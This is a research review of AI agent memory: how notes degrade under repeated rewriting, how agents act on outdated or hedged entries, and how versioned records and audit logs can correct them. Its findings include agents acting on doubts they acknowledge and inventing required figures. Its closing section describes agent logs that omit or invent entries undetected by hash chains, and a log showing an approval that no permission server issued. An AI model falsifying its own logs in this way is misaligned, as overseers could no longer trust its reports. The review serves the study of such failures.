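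*Useful Memories* says in its abstract that agents free to choose when to consolidate their memories were twice as accurate as the others, but its ten-run comparison of update methods doesn't show this. Agents with that choice scored 49.0%, against 43.2% for the others, when updates came after every puzzle, and 39.8% against 47.8% when updates came after every eight. So this freedom probably matters less than whether agents can still read the episodes.

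Waiting for more episodes before consolidating them also helped. Models had trouble telling which episodes belonged together, and an agent that wasn't forced to consolidate took 568 examples to collect at least one episode of each of the six puzzle types. When consolidation was forced, showing the model 32 puzzles at a time instead of one raised its accuracy after the last update from 43.2% to 59.0%.

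Raw logs did well outside the puzzles too. In four repeats of the household simulation, a smaller version of GPT-5.4 succeeded 51.6% of the time without memory, 91.1% with summarised logs of earlier attempts, and 57% to 75% with lessons written by three published methods. But in a test of everyday app tasks, notes sometimes beat the logs by a few points. Dylan Zhang and colleagues don't think agents can keep everything for ever, because the logs grow without limit and some lessons only emerge from comparing many episodes.

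### Do better models avoid the problem?

Four newer models had full control over their notes through a coding agent called OpenCode, with as much time to reason as each model allowed. All four improved at first and then declined.

| Model | Without memory | Best score | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
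| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

Claude Sonnet 5 still did better with its notes than without them. GPT-5.5, the strongest of the four models, gained almost nothing from its notes and ended up worse off. The test had only 50 puzzles, so each was worth 2 points, and measuring a decline from a run's best score exaggerates it. The fact that all four models declined is therefore stronger evidence than the size of any one drop.

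Padding the instructions to about 790,000 tokens with irrelevant puzzles lowered accuracy by less than 4 points, so the amount of text wasn't the problem. Seven published memory systems also fell from their best score in at least one test, though some barely fell with a better model. On an app test, a system called ACE lost 50 points with the smaller version of GPT-5.4 and 10 with Claude Sonnet 5.

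Better instructions recovered some of the lost accuracy. When a program automatically tested and improved the model's instructions, accuracy with the damaged notes rose from 47.9% to 66.3%. The final instructions were to work out the rule from the examples first and to treat any stored strategy as a tentative hint, which amounts to flagging the whole memory as doubtful.

### The case for dreaming

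Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) is more optimistic about rewriting. An agent has to decide what to note before it knows what will matter, so Anthropic argues for scheduled reviews of notes and past sessions, which it calls "dreaming."

*会做梦的AI，记性反而更好？* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, describes one experiment in which Claude played Pokémon Red and had to cross a mountain from west to east. The player can drop down a ledge near the western entrance but can't climb back up. Claude wrongly noted that a building it used as a landmark was on the eastern side, so when it left the building, it recorded the mountain as crossed. It then fell off the ledge three times and never reached the next city.

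The researchers ran dreaming on the notes containing this mistake. Claude compared the notes with the session logs, which served the same purpose as the recording in the clinic. It found the error, rewrote the entry, and then crossed the mountain using the corrected note. This was a single case, but it shows how a review can repair an entry the agent had kept trusting.

A larger test used about 350,000 internal documents from a software company that Anthropic had bought. Agents running Claude Opus 5 built a wiki about the documents' contents over 128 dreaming sessions. Each session continued from the last, merged duplicate pages and checked claims against the original documents. Claude then answered 25 questions.

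| What Claude could use | Grading criteria met |
|---|---|
| Wiki after 2 sessions | 13% |
| Wiki after 128 sessions | 48% |
| Search of the original documents | 53% |
| Both the search and the wiki | 61% |

Repeated rewriting improved these notes. But even after 128 sessions, the wiki alone did slightly worse than a search of the originals, and it was most useful alongside them. Having both also saved Claude about 20,000 tokens per question, though building the wiki first took a lot of computation.

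The wiki helped most with questions that draw on several documents. On 24 questions about company mergers, Claude scored 87% with a wiki and 73% with search alone. The wiki made no clear difference where a single document usually held the answer. For one set of ten documents, Claude wrote a wiki 1.77 times as long as the documents.

Consolidation also went wrong when several agents wrote to one shared table of contract terms and overwrote each other's entries. A brief based on that table contained only 41 of the 57 facts it needed. Claude then revised the instructions for building the wiki so that each contract had its own page, written by a single agent, with the terms quoted word for word instead of summarised. After this change, the briefs covered more of the facts.

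Some of Anthropic's other figures show the benefit of having notes, not of dreaming. *에이전트 메모리, 많이 저장하기보다 검증하고 다시 정리하기 (feat. Anthropic)* (박, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.838 with notes and 0.655 without on a series of database questions. Claude learned the correct answer after each question, so it could test a rule before storing it. According to 机器之心, Opus 5 was the first model whose notes mostly recorded how it knew a rule was right, while the older Sonnet 4.6 left lists of unchecked guesses.

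Searching the logs may be enough for strong models. In *The bitter lesson for agent memory*, a post from the software company Hatchery, Kumar (2026) reports that agents searching their own event logs match or beat specialised memory systems on the major memory tests, and that dreaming adds nothing for strong models. He argues that this is because a note compresses an event before anyone knows the question, whereas a search is run after the question is asked. He suggests keeping a log that nobody can alter and deriving any summaries from it.

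### Automatic updates or human review

According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic is letting Claude agents ‘dream’* (2026), Anthropic announced dreaming as a product on 6 May 2026, with a choice between automatic updates and human review.

Anthropic reports that in tests by Harvey, a legal AI company, its agents' completion rate rose about sixfold with dreaming, but Anthropic doesn't give the starting rate. The agents remembered things like workarounds for certain file types, and an agent soon finds out whether a workaround works. The result may not carry over to records like a patient's notes, where a wrong dose causes no error message.

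If updates are automatic, the doctor probably wouldn't see that "[dose unclear at 03:12]" had disappeared, so she would have no reason to open the note's earlier versions. If she reviews the changes first, she can notice the missing mark by comparing the old notes with the new one. To find out whether the patient really takes her tablet in the evening, the doctor also needs the source of that information. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes a log that records which agent and session a memory came from, so she would at least know where to look.

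If dreaming changes 60 notes a night and each takes two minutes to check, somebody has to spend two hours reviewing them every morning. To shorten that, the clinic could let the assistant merge notes about parking by itself and hold back for review any change to a dose, an allergy or a mark of doubt.

### Training an agent to update carefully

Developers can also train the model to make better updates. In *TRUSTMEM*, Yang, Paul and colleagues (2026) trained a small open model, Qwen3 4B, to take notes while reading a long text in pieces. After each piece, the model can add, revise or remove notes. During training, a second language model checked whether each update kept the important new information, left valid old notes intact, and added only what the text or earlier notes supported.

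Most earlier methods reward an agent only for its final answers, which makes it hard to tell which of many memory updates caused a mistake. TrustMem also rewards each update. In addition, it has the model produce several versions of the same update and trains it to prefer the version the checker rates highest over the one the checker rates lowest.

The table shows how often an update contained each kind of error. The figures for competing systems are calculated from TrustMem's rates and the reported reductions, and the best system may have differed by type of error.

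| Error | Best competing system | TrustMem | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission of important information | 13.5% | 8.08% | 40.1% |
| Corruption of a fact | 0.67% | 0.14% | 79.1% |
| Invention | 0.02% | 0.01% | 50.0% |

Omission is by far the most common error, and the one readers are least likely to notice. Invention was so rare that halving it means one fewer case in about 10,000 updates. One competing system moved Voltaire to the wrong century, and another recorded sample commands, such as one for adding an email address to contacts, as things a user had done.

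A language model, GPT-4o mini, also counted these errors and may have missed some. One of the notes that Yang and colleagues present as a success places an Australian air base "near Edinburgh, South Australia". The source text gives only the base's name, RAAF Base Edinburgh, and its distance from Adelaide. The model presumably inferred the town from the name, which is reasonable, but the note doesn't mark this as an inference.

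On a separate test with long conversations, TrustMem updated its memory correctly in 46.8% of the cases that called for a change and left the outdated memory as it was in 48.6%. It rarely wrote something false.

### Why the results differ

The studies tested notes against different alternatives. Dylan Zhang and colleagues compared them with raw episodes that a capable model could read in full, and the episodes usually did better. Yang and colleagues compared them with a search that returned only the two most relevant passages, and with giving a model the history. The notes scored 15 to 20 points higher on average. Anthropic added notes to a search of the originals, and the combination came out ahead. A clinic whose assistant can search its logs well has less to gain from consolidated notes than one whose assistant can't.

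The studies also differ in what the model could read when it rewrote its notes. In Anthropic's tests, it could check a claim against the original files or session logs, so a later session could correct an earlier mistake. In the puzzle experiments, each new puzzle came with a correct solution, but the model couldn't go back to earlier puzzles to check the notes it was editing.

The last difference is how often an agent rewrites. Suppose each rewrite has a 2% chance of losing a particular detail, such as the mark of doubt on the dose. If the agent writes each version from the previous one, the detail has to survive every rewrite, so its chance of lasting n rewrites is 0.98^n. If the agent writes each version from the logs, the chance stays at 98%, because the next rewrite can restore what the last one lost.

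| Rewrites over a year | Detail survives if each starts from the last version | If each starts from the logs |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly | 78% | 98% |
| Weekly | 35% | 98% |
| Nightly | Under 0.1% | 98% |

The 2% is invented, and real losses aren't independent, because a model that drops a bracket once will probably drop similar brackets again. But the calculation shows why an error rate that looks harmless in one update can be serious for a job that runs every night. It also fits the results from the 19 puzzles. In the original run, writing notes from all the solutions together did little or no harm even after 50 rounds, though the repeats showed that this method isn't safe either.

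Rereading every log each time takes a lot of computation, so the clinic could have its assistant consolidate the notes once a month, check each patient's page against that patient's own records, and copy doses word for word with any marks attached. If the clinic has erased its recordings, the assistant can find that two notes disagree about a dose but can't tell which one is right.

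## Do agents heed doubts recorded in their memory?

A mark such as "[dose unclear at 03:12]" can remain in the assistant's notes through every rewrite and still have no effect, because the next reader may be another AI agent that ignores it. An agent preparing repeat prescriptions, for example, might order 50 mg tablets despite the mark.

In two papers from June 2026, Alex Kwon, an independent researcher, studied how agents use doubtful notes. In most tests in the first paper, *Manufactured Confidence*, an agent reads a note about a colleague called Alice and decides whether she may use something on a computer system. The agent can grant her request, deny it, or escalate it to a person.

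### A role that went out of date

Kwon wrote conversations that mentioned early on that Alice had become an administrator, then moved on to other topics. Two memory products, mem0 and LangMem, turned each conversation into stored notes. Alice later lost the role in a conversation that neither product received. An agent running Claude Sonnet 4.6 then handled 16 requests with each product's notes, and wrongly granted 69% of them with mem0's and 75% with LangMem's. When the original conversation also mentioned that Alice had lost the role, both products updated their notes and the agent wrongly granted none of the requests.

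A memory product can record how old its information is, even if it never receives a correction to store. In Kwon's printed examples, mem0 gave an approximate date for the promotion, but this didn't prompt the agent to check. LangMem wrote "last week", which becomes more misleading as time passes. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 400 scenarios with outdated memories and found that the models often accept an outdated assumption in a user's question. They also struggled to recognise when one change makes related memories outdated, as when a patient moves house and probably changes pharmacy too.

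Kwon argues that memory products routinely turn tentative remarks into flat facts. Some of the evidence is weak, because several of the remarks Kwon gave mem0 and LangMem were casual but not tentative. A test of a third product, Zep, used real hedges. Zep turned "rumor has it" into a flat fact in 11 of 12 attempts, but never did so with "probably an admin" in 12 attempts.

Kwon's *FACTWASH* (2026) describes a program for catching such losses. The program flagged five of eight notes that mem0 had made from hedged hearsay. Lost doubts and sources accounted for 55% of the faulty notes made from conversational hearsay, but only 7% of those made from business email. Because a consultation is a conversation, the clinic should probably expect the higher figure.

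### Three ways to record the same doubt

Kwon compared a plain entry, an entry tagged as recorded earlier and never verified, and an entry with an instruction not to trust it and to escalate any decision that depended on it. The table shows how often agents wrongly granted access when the entry was false, and how often the tag made them escalate when the entry was true.

| Model | Wrong grants, plain entry | Wrong grants, "unverified" tag | True entries escalated because of the tag |
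|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77% | 18% | 42% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 77% | 33% | 74% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 77% | 71% | 19% |
| GPT-4o mini | 77% | 77% | 14% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 77% | 77% | 0% |

The tag prevented about three quarters of Sonnet's wrong grants and none of GPT-4o mini's or Qwen's. With GPT-4o mini it made things worse, because it also sent some good entries to a person. When the task was to keep a running total, the tag had no effect on any model, because the models used the doubtful figure in their calculations anyway.

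The instruction to distrust the entry eliminated wrong grants in all five models, but it also made them escalate every request when the entry was true. The test made this result almost inevitable, because the entry was the only information about Alice's role. A clinic that attached this instruction to all its doubtful doses would in effect send them all to the doctor.

The third way is to leave the doubt in the sentence, as the speaker expressed it. The table shows wrong grants for several wordings of the same false claim. An agent that fully believed the claim would score 81% on these requests.

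| Wording of the entry | Sonnet 4.6 | Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o mini | Qwen 2.5 72B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's clearance is admin | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% |
| The same, with "a user states" | 81% | 47% | 79% | 81% | 81% |
| Alice is reportedly an admin | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% | 68% |
| Alice is probably an admin | 0% | 0% | 40% | 40% | 24% |
| Rumor has it that Alice is an admin | 0% | 0% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
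| Recorded as admin but never verified | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Kwon concludes that agents respond to how confident an entry sounds rather than where it came from. Naming a user as the source made a clear difference only to Haiku. Attributing the information to the official system of record made no difference, but it could hardly have done so because the plain claim already had the maximum effect.

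"Reportedly" was the main exception among the hedges. GPT-4o mini and Llama never mentioned the doubt when explaining why they granted these requests. Sonnet mentioned it in 18 of 19 explanations but still granted the requests. So an agent can acknowledge a doubt in its written reasoning without acting on it. GPT-5.4, a stronger model, wrongly granted only 5% of requests across three hearsay wordings, while its smaller version wrongly granted 41%.

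The effect of a hedge also depends on the task. When agents had to approve expenses against an inflated budget figure, adding "probably" to the figure barely helped even Sonnet, which wrongly approved 33% of requests with the hedge and 38% without it. Saying that nobody had ever reconciled the figure lowered the rate of wrong approvals to between 0% and 5% for all five models.

That wording is very close to the "unverified" tag that GPT-4o mini and Qwen ignored. Kwon's explanation is that a model can separate a tag from a confident statement and ignore it, but can't do this with a doubt that is part of the statement. This may be right, but other phrases that put the doubt in the sentence, such as "though this is unverified", were less reliable on the same two models. A clinic would have to test its exact wording on the model it uses, and again after each update.

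A memory product can also do more to keep hedges when it writes notes. In a small test, Kwon told the model writing them never to turn a tentative claim into a settled fact. Wrong grants based on hearsay fell from 45% to 10%, and escalations rose from 35% to 70%. Notes made from confident statements stayed confident, so the agent kept acting on them.

### A second source

None of these marks indicated whether the entry was true. Kwon therefore gave three models access to a staff directory that listed Alice's actual role and told them to check the entry against it. All three then decided every request correctly and escalated none. The models also followed the directory when the entry was phrased as a plain fact, so the benefit came from the directory, not the warning.

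Kwon's directory was always right, but a real second source may be as outdated as the memory. For instance, the clinic's prescribing agent could check a dose against the pharmacy's dispensing record, but if the doctor changed the dose this morning, the pharmacy will still have the old one.

### A larger test with newer models

Kwon's results come from invented situations and small sets of requests, and three of the five main models date from 2024. The differences between models need particular caution, because Kwon withdraws nine earlier claims in a later paper, *Explicit, Not Longer* (2026), including one that an effect occurred in some Claude models but not others. That pattern came from a set of ten examples and disappeared with sixty.

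The nearest thing to an independent replication is *When Memory Becomes Authority* (Zhan, Guo and colleagues, 2026). They built 350 pairs of conversations that contain the same claim from different sources. In one pair, the user says in the first conversation that her home city is Asterhaven, while in the second the claim comes from a third-party report that she never confirms. Either conversation might be stored in memory as "The user's home city is Asterhaven". An agent later gets a task that needs this information, and it should act on the memory only if the user was the source.

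The table gives averages for seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

| What the agent read | Acted when only another source had made the claim | Acted when the user had made it |
|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 50.3% | 49.4% |
| With a warning that memory may be unreliable | 26.2% | 26.1% |
| With the source named in the sentence | 40.5% | 53.6% |
| With a label and a rule for using it | 5.8% | 53.9% |
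| With the source, the label and the rule | 2.7% | 53.9% |

Like Kwon's instruction to distrust an entry, the general warning discouraged good and bad actions equally. Its effect also varied greatly between models. It almost stopped GLM 5.2 from acting but had little effect on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Naming the source helped more than Kwon's results would suggest, but agents still acted wrongly in two out of five cases.

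The labels worked because the agent also had a rule for what each one permitted. For instance, it couldn't use a claim labelled "unendorsed" to decide on a protected action until the user confirmed the claim. The clinic could similarly require the doctor to confirm any dose labelled "unclear" before it goes on a prescription. One model, GPT-5.4 mini, still acted wrongly in 33% of cases with the label and rule, and in 13% when the sentence also named the source.

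In those tests, the researchers supplied the correct labels. When a model assigned the labels in a complete system, wrong actions fell from 16.9% to zero and the task success rate stayed at about 40%. Zhan and colleagues were testing whether the agent had permission to use a claim, which might be true regardless of who made it. Their result therefore supports Kwon's result on how agents treat marks in memory, but they didn't test doubt about whether an entry is correct.

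A labelled doubt is also more likely to survive compression than one in brackets. In *Explicit, Not Longer*, Kwon had models compress eight notes into 25 words or fewer. With Claude Haiku 4.5, a doubt survived in 30% of cases when it had its own labelled line, such as "CERTAINTY: rumor", and in 14% when it was in brackets. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 56% and 41%. A second set of 60 claims, with the prediction published in advance, gave nearly the same result for Haiku. Putting the doubt in a full sentence worked about as well as a label, but making the bracketed note longer didn't help.

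The labels did worst when two sources disagreed, because the format had room for only one source. The clinic's recording and its March prescription also disagree.

### A wrong total without its items

Sometimes the doubt comes later, when a person tells the agent that an entry is wrong. Kwon's second paper, *Reclaim Evaluation* (2026), examines what the agent must have kept to correct the entry.

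In one example, a shopper buys 7 notebooks at $4 and 9 pens at $2, for a total of $46. A false statement that the pens cost $27 leads the model to a total of $55. The model's memory note keeps the conclusion, "the total before tax was $55", but not the list of items. In a new session, somebody points out that the subtotal for the pens is wrong and asks for the right total. The model can't work it out because the note doesn't contain the quantities or prices. On 32 problems of this kind, no model that Kwon tested, however capable, recovered the right answer from such a note.

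Kwon then replaced the note with an empty one. The table shows how often eight models stated a wrong total instead of saying they couldn't tell.

| Model | With the wrong total in memory | With an empty memory |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 93% | 54% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 86% | 3% |
| Grok 4.3 | 57% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 0% |

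Four of the eight models did worse with the wrong note than with no note. Grok repeated the stored total whenever it answered. DeepSeek and Qwen more often made up a different wrong number, so the note seems to have made them more likely to guess in general.

The four cautious models weren't cautious in every test. In one based on real dialogues about restaurant and travel bookings, Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong time from its memory in 49% of cases. It always added that the time was unverified, but a booking program that reads only the answer field would miss the warning.

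### Forms that require an answer

All the models could decline to answer in these tests, but many programs don't allow that. When an agent calls another program, it often has to fill in a form, which may require a number.

Kwon repeated the arithmetic test with such a form. Sonnet and Grok now entered the wrong total from memory every time, Opus did so 85% of the time, GPT-4o mini 81%, GPT-5.4 72% and Llama 3.1 8B 49%. When the form also accepted "INSUFFICIENT" as an answer, the four cautious models went back to abstaining and Grok stopped giving wrong answers, but Llama gave more wrong answers than it had in free text.

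When the memory was empty, most models made up the required number, though it never matched the wrong total. Sonnet left the field blank in half of these cases. A made-up dose is no safer for a patient than an outdated one, so deleting a doubtful entry helps only if the agent can leave the dose unspecified.

The same thing happened when agents had to exchange items for customers of an online shop, using a memory that no longer contained what each customer had asked for.

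| Model | Wrong exchanges if the agent could pass the case to a person | If it couldn't |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 79% |
| Grok 4.3 | 7% | 92% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 4% |

Opus usually refused to act even when the instructions offered no alternative. GPT-4o mini and three open Llama models made the wrong exchange in 78% to 96% of cases, even though they could have passed the case on. There were only 12 different cases, so the exact percentages mean little, but the effect of removing the option is large.

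### Keep the items, drop the total

Kwon's remedy is a source-first policy. The note keeps whatever the agent needs to work out the answer and, if space is short, drops the answer itself. For the shopping example, it would read "7 notebooks at $4, 9 pens at $2". The agent can calculate the total from this, but if the note held only the total, it could not recover the quantities and prices.

With notes that Kwon constructed by hand, two models recovered the right total in 99% to 100% of cases. Padding the other notes with filler until they were at least as long made no difference, so the improvement didn't come from the extra length. Leaving out the wrong total also helped Llama 3.1 8B, which recovered the right answer slightly less often (95%) when the note contained both the items and that total. Stronger models weren't affected.

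The policy works less well when a model has to decide what to keep. When Llama 3.1 8B was given a single instruction to preserve the facts needed for recalculation, its notes allowed recovery in 49% to 88% of cases, depending on the task and on which model read them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote better notes and recovered every total from them. On logic puzzles, notes written with this instruction worked no better than ordinary summaries.

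The source must also fit in the note. With a limit of 300 characters, a list of five purchases fitted but a list of six didn't, and recovery fell from 100% to zero. In all 96 attempts, Opus added up the remaining items and presented the result as the full total without a warning. Kwon then added a line with the number of original items still in the note. With this line, Opus pointed out the gap or abstained in 94 of 96 attempts, but Llama 3.1 8B did so in only 6, so the benefit of recording a doubt again depended on the model.

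Irrelevant details can push the items that matter out of a note, a problem an AI scribe faces in every consultation. When Kwon mixed four purchases with eight products that the shopper had considered but not bought, the note filled up with irrelevant details and recovery again fell to zero.

*Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) gives independent support for keeping the source. It describes a different system, WikiTrace, which links each lesson in an agent's memory to the logs it came from. The lesson may still be wrong, but the agent can use the link to check it. Across five benchmarks, the links helped agents solve more tasks and spoil fewer than the same lessons did on their own.

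### When to delete a doubtful entry

For an agent, deleting a doubtful entry is often better than leaving it unmarked. The rough comparison below uses the same invented figures as the earlier one for doubtful entries: an error costs 100, asking a person costs 5, and the entry has a 60% chance of being right. It assumes that the person answers correctly and that agents respond to a tag as they did in Kwon's access test. In the last row, the agent itself listens to the recording, which costs 1, and still gets 2% of doses wrong.

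| What the prescribing agent finds | Average cost |
|---|---|
| "50 mg", unmarked | 40 |
| "50 mg [unverified]", read by Llama 3.1 70B | 38 |
| "50 mg [unverified]", read by Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12 |
| No dose, and the agent can ask | 5 |
| No dose, and the form requires a number | Up to 100 |
| "50 mg [unclear, recording at 03:12]", and the agent listens | 3 |

With these penalties, deleting an entry is better than leaving it unmarked whenever it is less than 95% likely to be right, provided the agent notices the gap and can ask about it. The agent would notice a missing dose, but it would notice a missing allergy only if the deletion left a tombstone, a marker showing that an entry was removed.

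Deleting an entry is also better than adding a tag with no source. Such a tag can at most make the agent ask, which it would do anyway if the dose were missing, and some agents ignore the tag. Leaving an entry unmarked causes a further problem. *Belief Memory* (2026) gives the example of an agent that has stored "API X failed". The agent becomes less likely to try that service again, so it never finds out that the service now works. *Belief Memory* proposes storing several possible values with their probabilities, which would at least let the clinic's file include both 50 mg and 25 mg.

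A flag with its source is better than both deletion and an unmarked entry if the recording still exists, the agent can use it, and a rule makes the agent check before it prescribes. If the clinic has erased the recording, hiding the dose from the agent is safer. The doctor may still want to know that the note once listed 50 mg, so the clinic shouldn't destroy the entry just because an agent can't be trusted with it.

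## How can an entry be corrected without losing its history?

If every entry in a file has a status, agents can read only the entries marked as current. This hides a doubtful dose from agents but keeps it in the file, where the doctor can still open it.

### One fact, step by step

In an invented example, a programming assistant keeps notes about an online shop, including which database program stores the orders. Ana and Ben work on the shop's software. The table shows every entry on file after each step.

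| Step | Value | True from | True until | Recorded | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 March: Ana says the database is Postgres | Postgres | 3 March | | 3 March | current |
| 10 April: Ana says they switched to MySQL on 1 April | Postgres | 3 March | 1 April | 3 March | superseded |
| | MySQL | 1 April | | 10 April | current |
| 20 April: Ben says the switch never happened | Postgres | 3 March | 1 April | 3 March | superseded |
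| | MySQL | 1 April | | 10 April | current, contested |
| | Postgres | 1 April | | 20 April | alternative |
| 22 April: the assistant checks the server and finds MySQL | Postgres | 3 March | 1 April | 3 March | superseded |
| | MySQL | 1 April | | 10 April | current |
| | Postgres | 1 April | | 20 April | wrong |

If Ana had instead taken back her message about MySQL, the assistant could have revoked that entry. Because each entry would link to the one it replaced, the assistant could then find Postgres and make it current again. If she asked the assistant to forget the database, it would erase all three values and leave a tombstone, such as "database: deleted at Ana's request, 25 April".

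The "true from" date is when a fact became true, and the "recorded" date is when the assistant stored it. Suppose the assistant wrote a backup script for Postgres on 5 April, and it failed. The "true from" date shows that the shop was already using MySQL, and the "recorded" date shows that nobody told the assistant until five days later. *A Graph-Native Bitemporal Memory Store for Conversational AI Agents* (2026) calls these dates valid time and transaction time. The system in *Less Context, More Accuracy* (2026) stores both, along with each fact's source and a link to the fact it replaced.

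Dates also help a system recognise a real conflict. *TOKI* (2026) counts two entries as contradictory only if they give different values for the same property and their periods overlap. Ana's two statements are therefore compatible, while Ben's conflicts with her second one.

### Why keeping everything can be worse than keeping nothing

Old entries are harmless only if agents stop acting on them. *TEPA* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) simulates tasks in which an agent has to choose the right tool. At some point the right tool changes, and the agent isn't told. The table gives success rates after this change, over 50 runs.

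| Memory | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Append-only: every entry stays in active use | 0.210 |
| No memory | 0.309 |
| Clears its entries after detecting a failure | 0.796 |
| TEPA: revokes contradicted entries but keeps them for audit | 0.950 |

An agent without memory sometimes picks the right tool by luck, but one that follows an outdated note fails every time. Suppose an agent follows outdated notes on a share s of its tasks, and succeeds on the others at a rate v. If its success rate without memory is n, then memory does more harm than good when

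(1 − s) × v < n

If an agent succeeds on 95% of tasks when it follows current notes and on 30.9% without memory, memory makes it do worse once it follows outdated notes on more than about 67% of tasks. If it succeeds on 83.7% without memory, the limit drops to 12%. In a test where user preferences changed, the agent without memory did succeed 83.7% of the time, while append-only memory scored 13.8%. A version of TEPA that also tried out new entries before using them scored 87.2%, hardly better than no memory.

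TEPA revokes an entry only after several bad results, so most of its errors came shortly after the reversal. A simpler method that replaces an old entry with the latest success did no better than append-only memory. The old entry kept the agent from trying other tools, so there was no new success to store.

These simulations used fixed rules instead of a language model, and every entry had a clear label for what it was about. Archiving the revoked entries did not contribute to the 0.950 score, which came from taking them out of use, so deleting only the contradicted entries would presumably have scored the same. The archive is useful when somebody wants to know why the agent chose a tool last month, or when a revoked entry turns out to have been right.

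### Accept, contest, reject, revoke, resolve

In *Memory of Memory*, Qin and Lu (2026) built a memory in which a language model chooses one of several operations for each new piece of information.

| Operation | Current value afterwards | What happens to the other value |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | The new one | Kept as superseded |
| Reject | The new one | Kept as wrong |
| Contest | The old one, marked as contested | The new one is kept as an alternative |
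| Revoke | The previous one, if there is one | Kept as revoked, with a tombstone |
| Resolve | The alternative that proved right | Kept as wrong |

The difference between "superseded" and "wrong" matters in a clinic. If the doctor raised a dose from 25 mg to 50 mg, the patient took 25 mg until then. If the scribe misheard the dose and wrote 25 mg by mistake, the patient may never have taken that amount, and a side effect in that period needs another explanation.

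Qin and Lu tested revoking with 140 short histories. Each gave an object's location, then a false report that it had moved, and later a message that the report was an error. This message didn't repeat the original location. The memory recovered it every time. A version that deleted replaced values never did, and couldn't have, because it no longer held the original location.

When the correction came straight after the error, the memory product Zep still had the original location in every case but never restored it, because none of its operations could make an old entry current again. A system therefore needs a way to reinstate old values as well as keep them.

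In another test, two reports disagreed and nothing indicated which was right. Qin and Lu's memory system flagged the conflict every time, and after a later check settled it, 97.9% of the system's answers were right. A search of the raw reports also detected nearly every conflict, but only 57.1% of its answers were right after the check.

These histories used simple, artificial sentences. In longer chats, where people mention changes in passing, answers drawn from the memory's current values were right for 52.6% of 78 questions about updated facts, compared with 69.2% for answers found by searching the conversations. The small model that wrote the entries missed some changes and filed others under a new name, so the old value stayed marked as current. A larger model missed fewer changes but still had trouble with the names. A clinic could avoid much of this by giving the assistant fixed fields,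 such as one for each drug's dose.

### Who decides which value is current?

Qin and Lu's memory system doesn't account for how reliable a source is, so an untrustworthy message can replace a good entry. *LEDGER* (Islam, Shuvo and colleagues, 2026) leaves less to the model, which proposes facts while fixed rules determine what happens to them.

LEDGER gives the most trust to users, program output and code changes, less to documents, and the least to the assistant's own statements. A new value supersedes the current one only if its source is at least as trusted. Otherwise LEDGER stores it as disputed. The assistant can never set a value by itself, and a value has to appear word for word in its source, which rules out many unmarked imputations.

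Islam and colleagues tested LEDGER on simulated programming projects, with and without a search of the raw conversations for questions the stored facts couldn't answer. All the systems used the same model to answer.

| Memory | Right answers, projects used in development | Right answers, new projects |
|---|---|---|
| LEDGER with search | 94.3% | 91.1% |
| LEDGER alone | 90.9% | 88.2% |
| Full history with every question | 82.1% | 83.3% |
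| Search of the history alone | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| Mem0 | 66.8% | 66.2% |
| No memory | 29.5% | 29.4% |

On the development projects, LEDGER with search showed the answering model an outdated, later or untrusted value in 16 of 512 questions, compared with 249 when the model got the full history. The model often picked the right value even when it was shown one of these, so the two methods differ less in accuracy.

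Islam and colleagues wrote both the rules and the projects, and in the projects the less trusted source was always wrong. The test therefore measures how well LEDGER follows its ranking, not whether the ranking is sensible. On ordinary chats from another benchmark, LEDGER alone got 41.0% right. A version that always added search results got 74.8%, the same score as using the full history, with about 1% of the text.

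In a clinic, if the ranking puts the doctor's words above documents, a hospital letter with a newer, correct dose can't replace the dose she mentioned in March. LEDGER would store the letter's dose as disputed and never show it to the agent, so the doctor would have to look through the disputed entries to find it. Contesting the old dose instead would put a mark where she can see it. LEDGER also gives every change the date of the message that reports it, so it would have recorded the shop's switch to MySQL as happening on 10 April.

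*MEMOIR* (Anand, Raj and colleagues, 2026) has a language model judge three times, with differently worded questions, whether a new entry replaces an old one. If the answer is yes at least twice, MEMOIR retires the old entry but keeps it, so that somebody can reverse the decision. In a preliminary test with 24 replacements, this feature prevented 68 of 82 retrievals of outdated entries. According to the paper, the large-scale test is still pending.

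### Who writes the history?

A history is useful for checking an agent only if the agent can't rewrite it. According to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026), most agents keep a simple log file that a malicious tool can overwrite. The paper recommends restricting who can write to the log and using storage that either allows only additions or reveals tampering.

Hash chains are a common way to reveal tampering. Each log entry includes a short code computed from the previous entry, so a later change breaks the chain. But a hash chain can't reveal that an entry was false from the start. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) made an agent's software omit or invent text in its own log during 28 runs, and the log's hash chain passed the check every time.

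They then had the test environment keep a second log, outside the agent's software, of what passed between that software and the model. Comparing the two logs revealed 64 of 66 alterations, with no false alarms on 84 intact logs. People and models that read only the agent's log did much worse. The most careful model detected 49% of alterations and wrongly flagged 5% of intact logs, and panels of three people detected 37% of alterations.

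Logs can also be incomplete even when nobody has tampered with them. SWE-agent, a widely used programming agent, left some of the model's requests out of its log in 19 of 28 runs. None of the 16 agent frameworks that Dai and colleagues examined kept a log that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it.

Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, gives an invented example of what a second log can settle. A firm claims that a person approves every email its agent sends outside the firm. For one email, the agent's log contains a confirmation from its own chat window, but the server that issues permissions has no matching approval. The mail system's log shows the email was sent. Similarly, if the clinic's assistant writes "doctor confirmed 50 mg", somebody should be able to check this against a sign-off that the assistant can't create.

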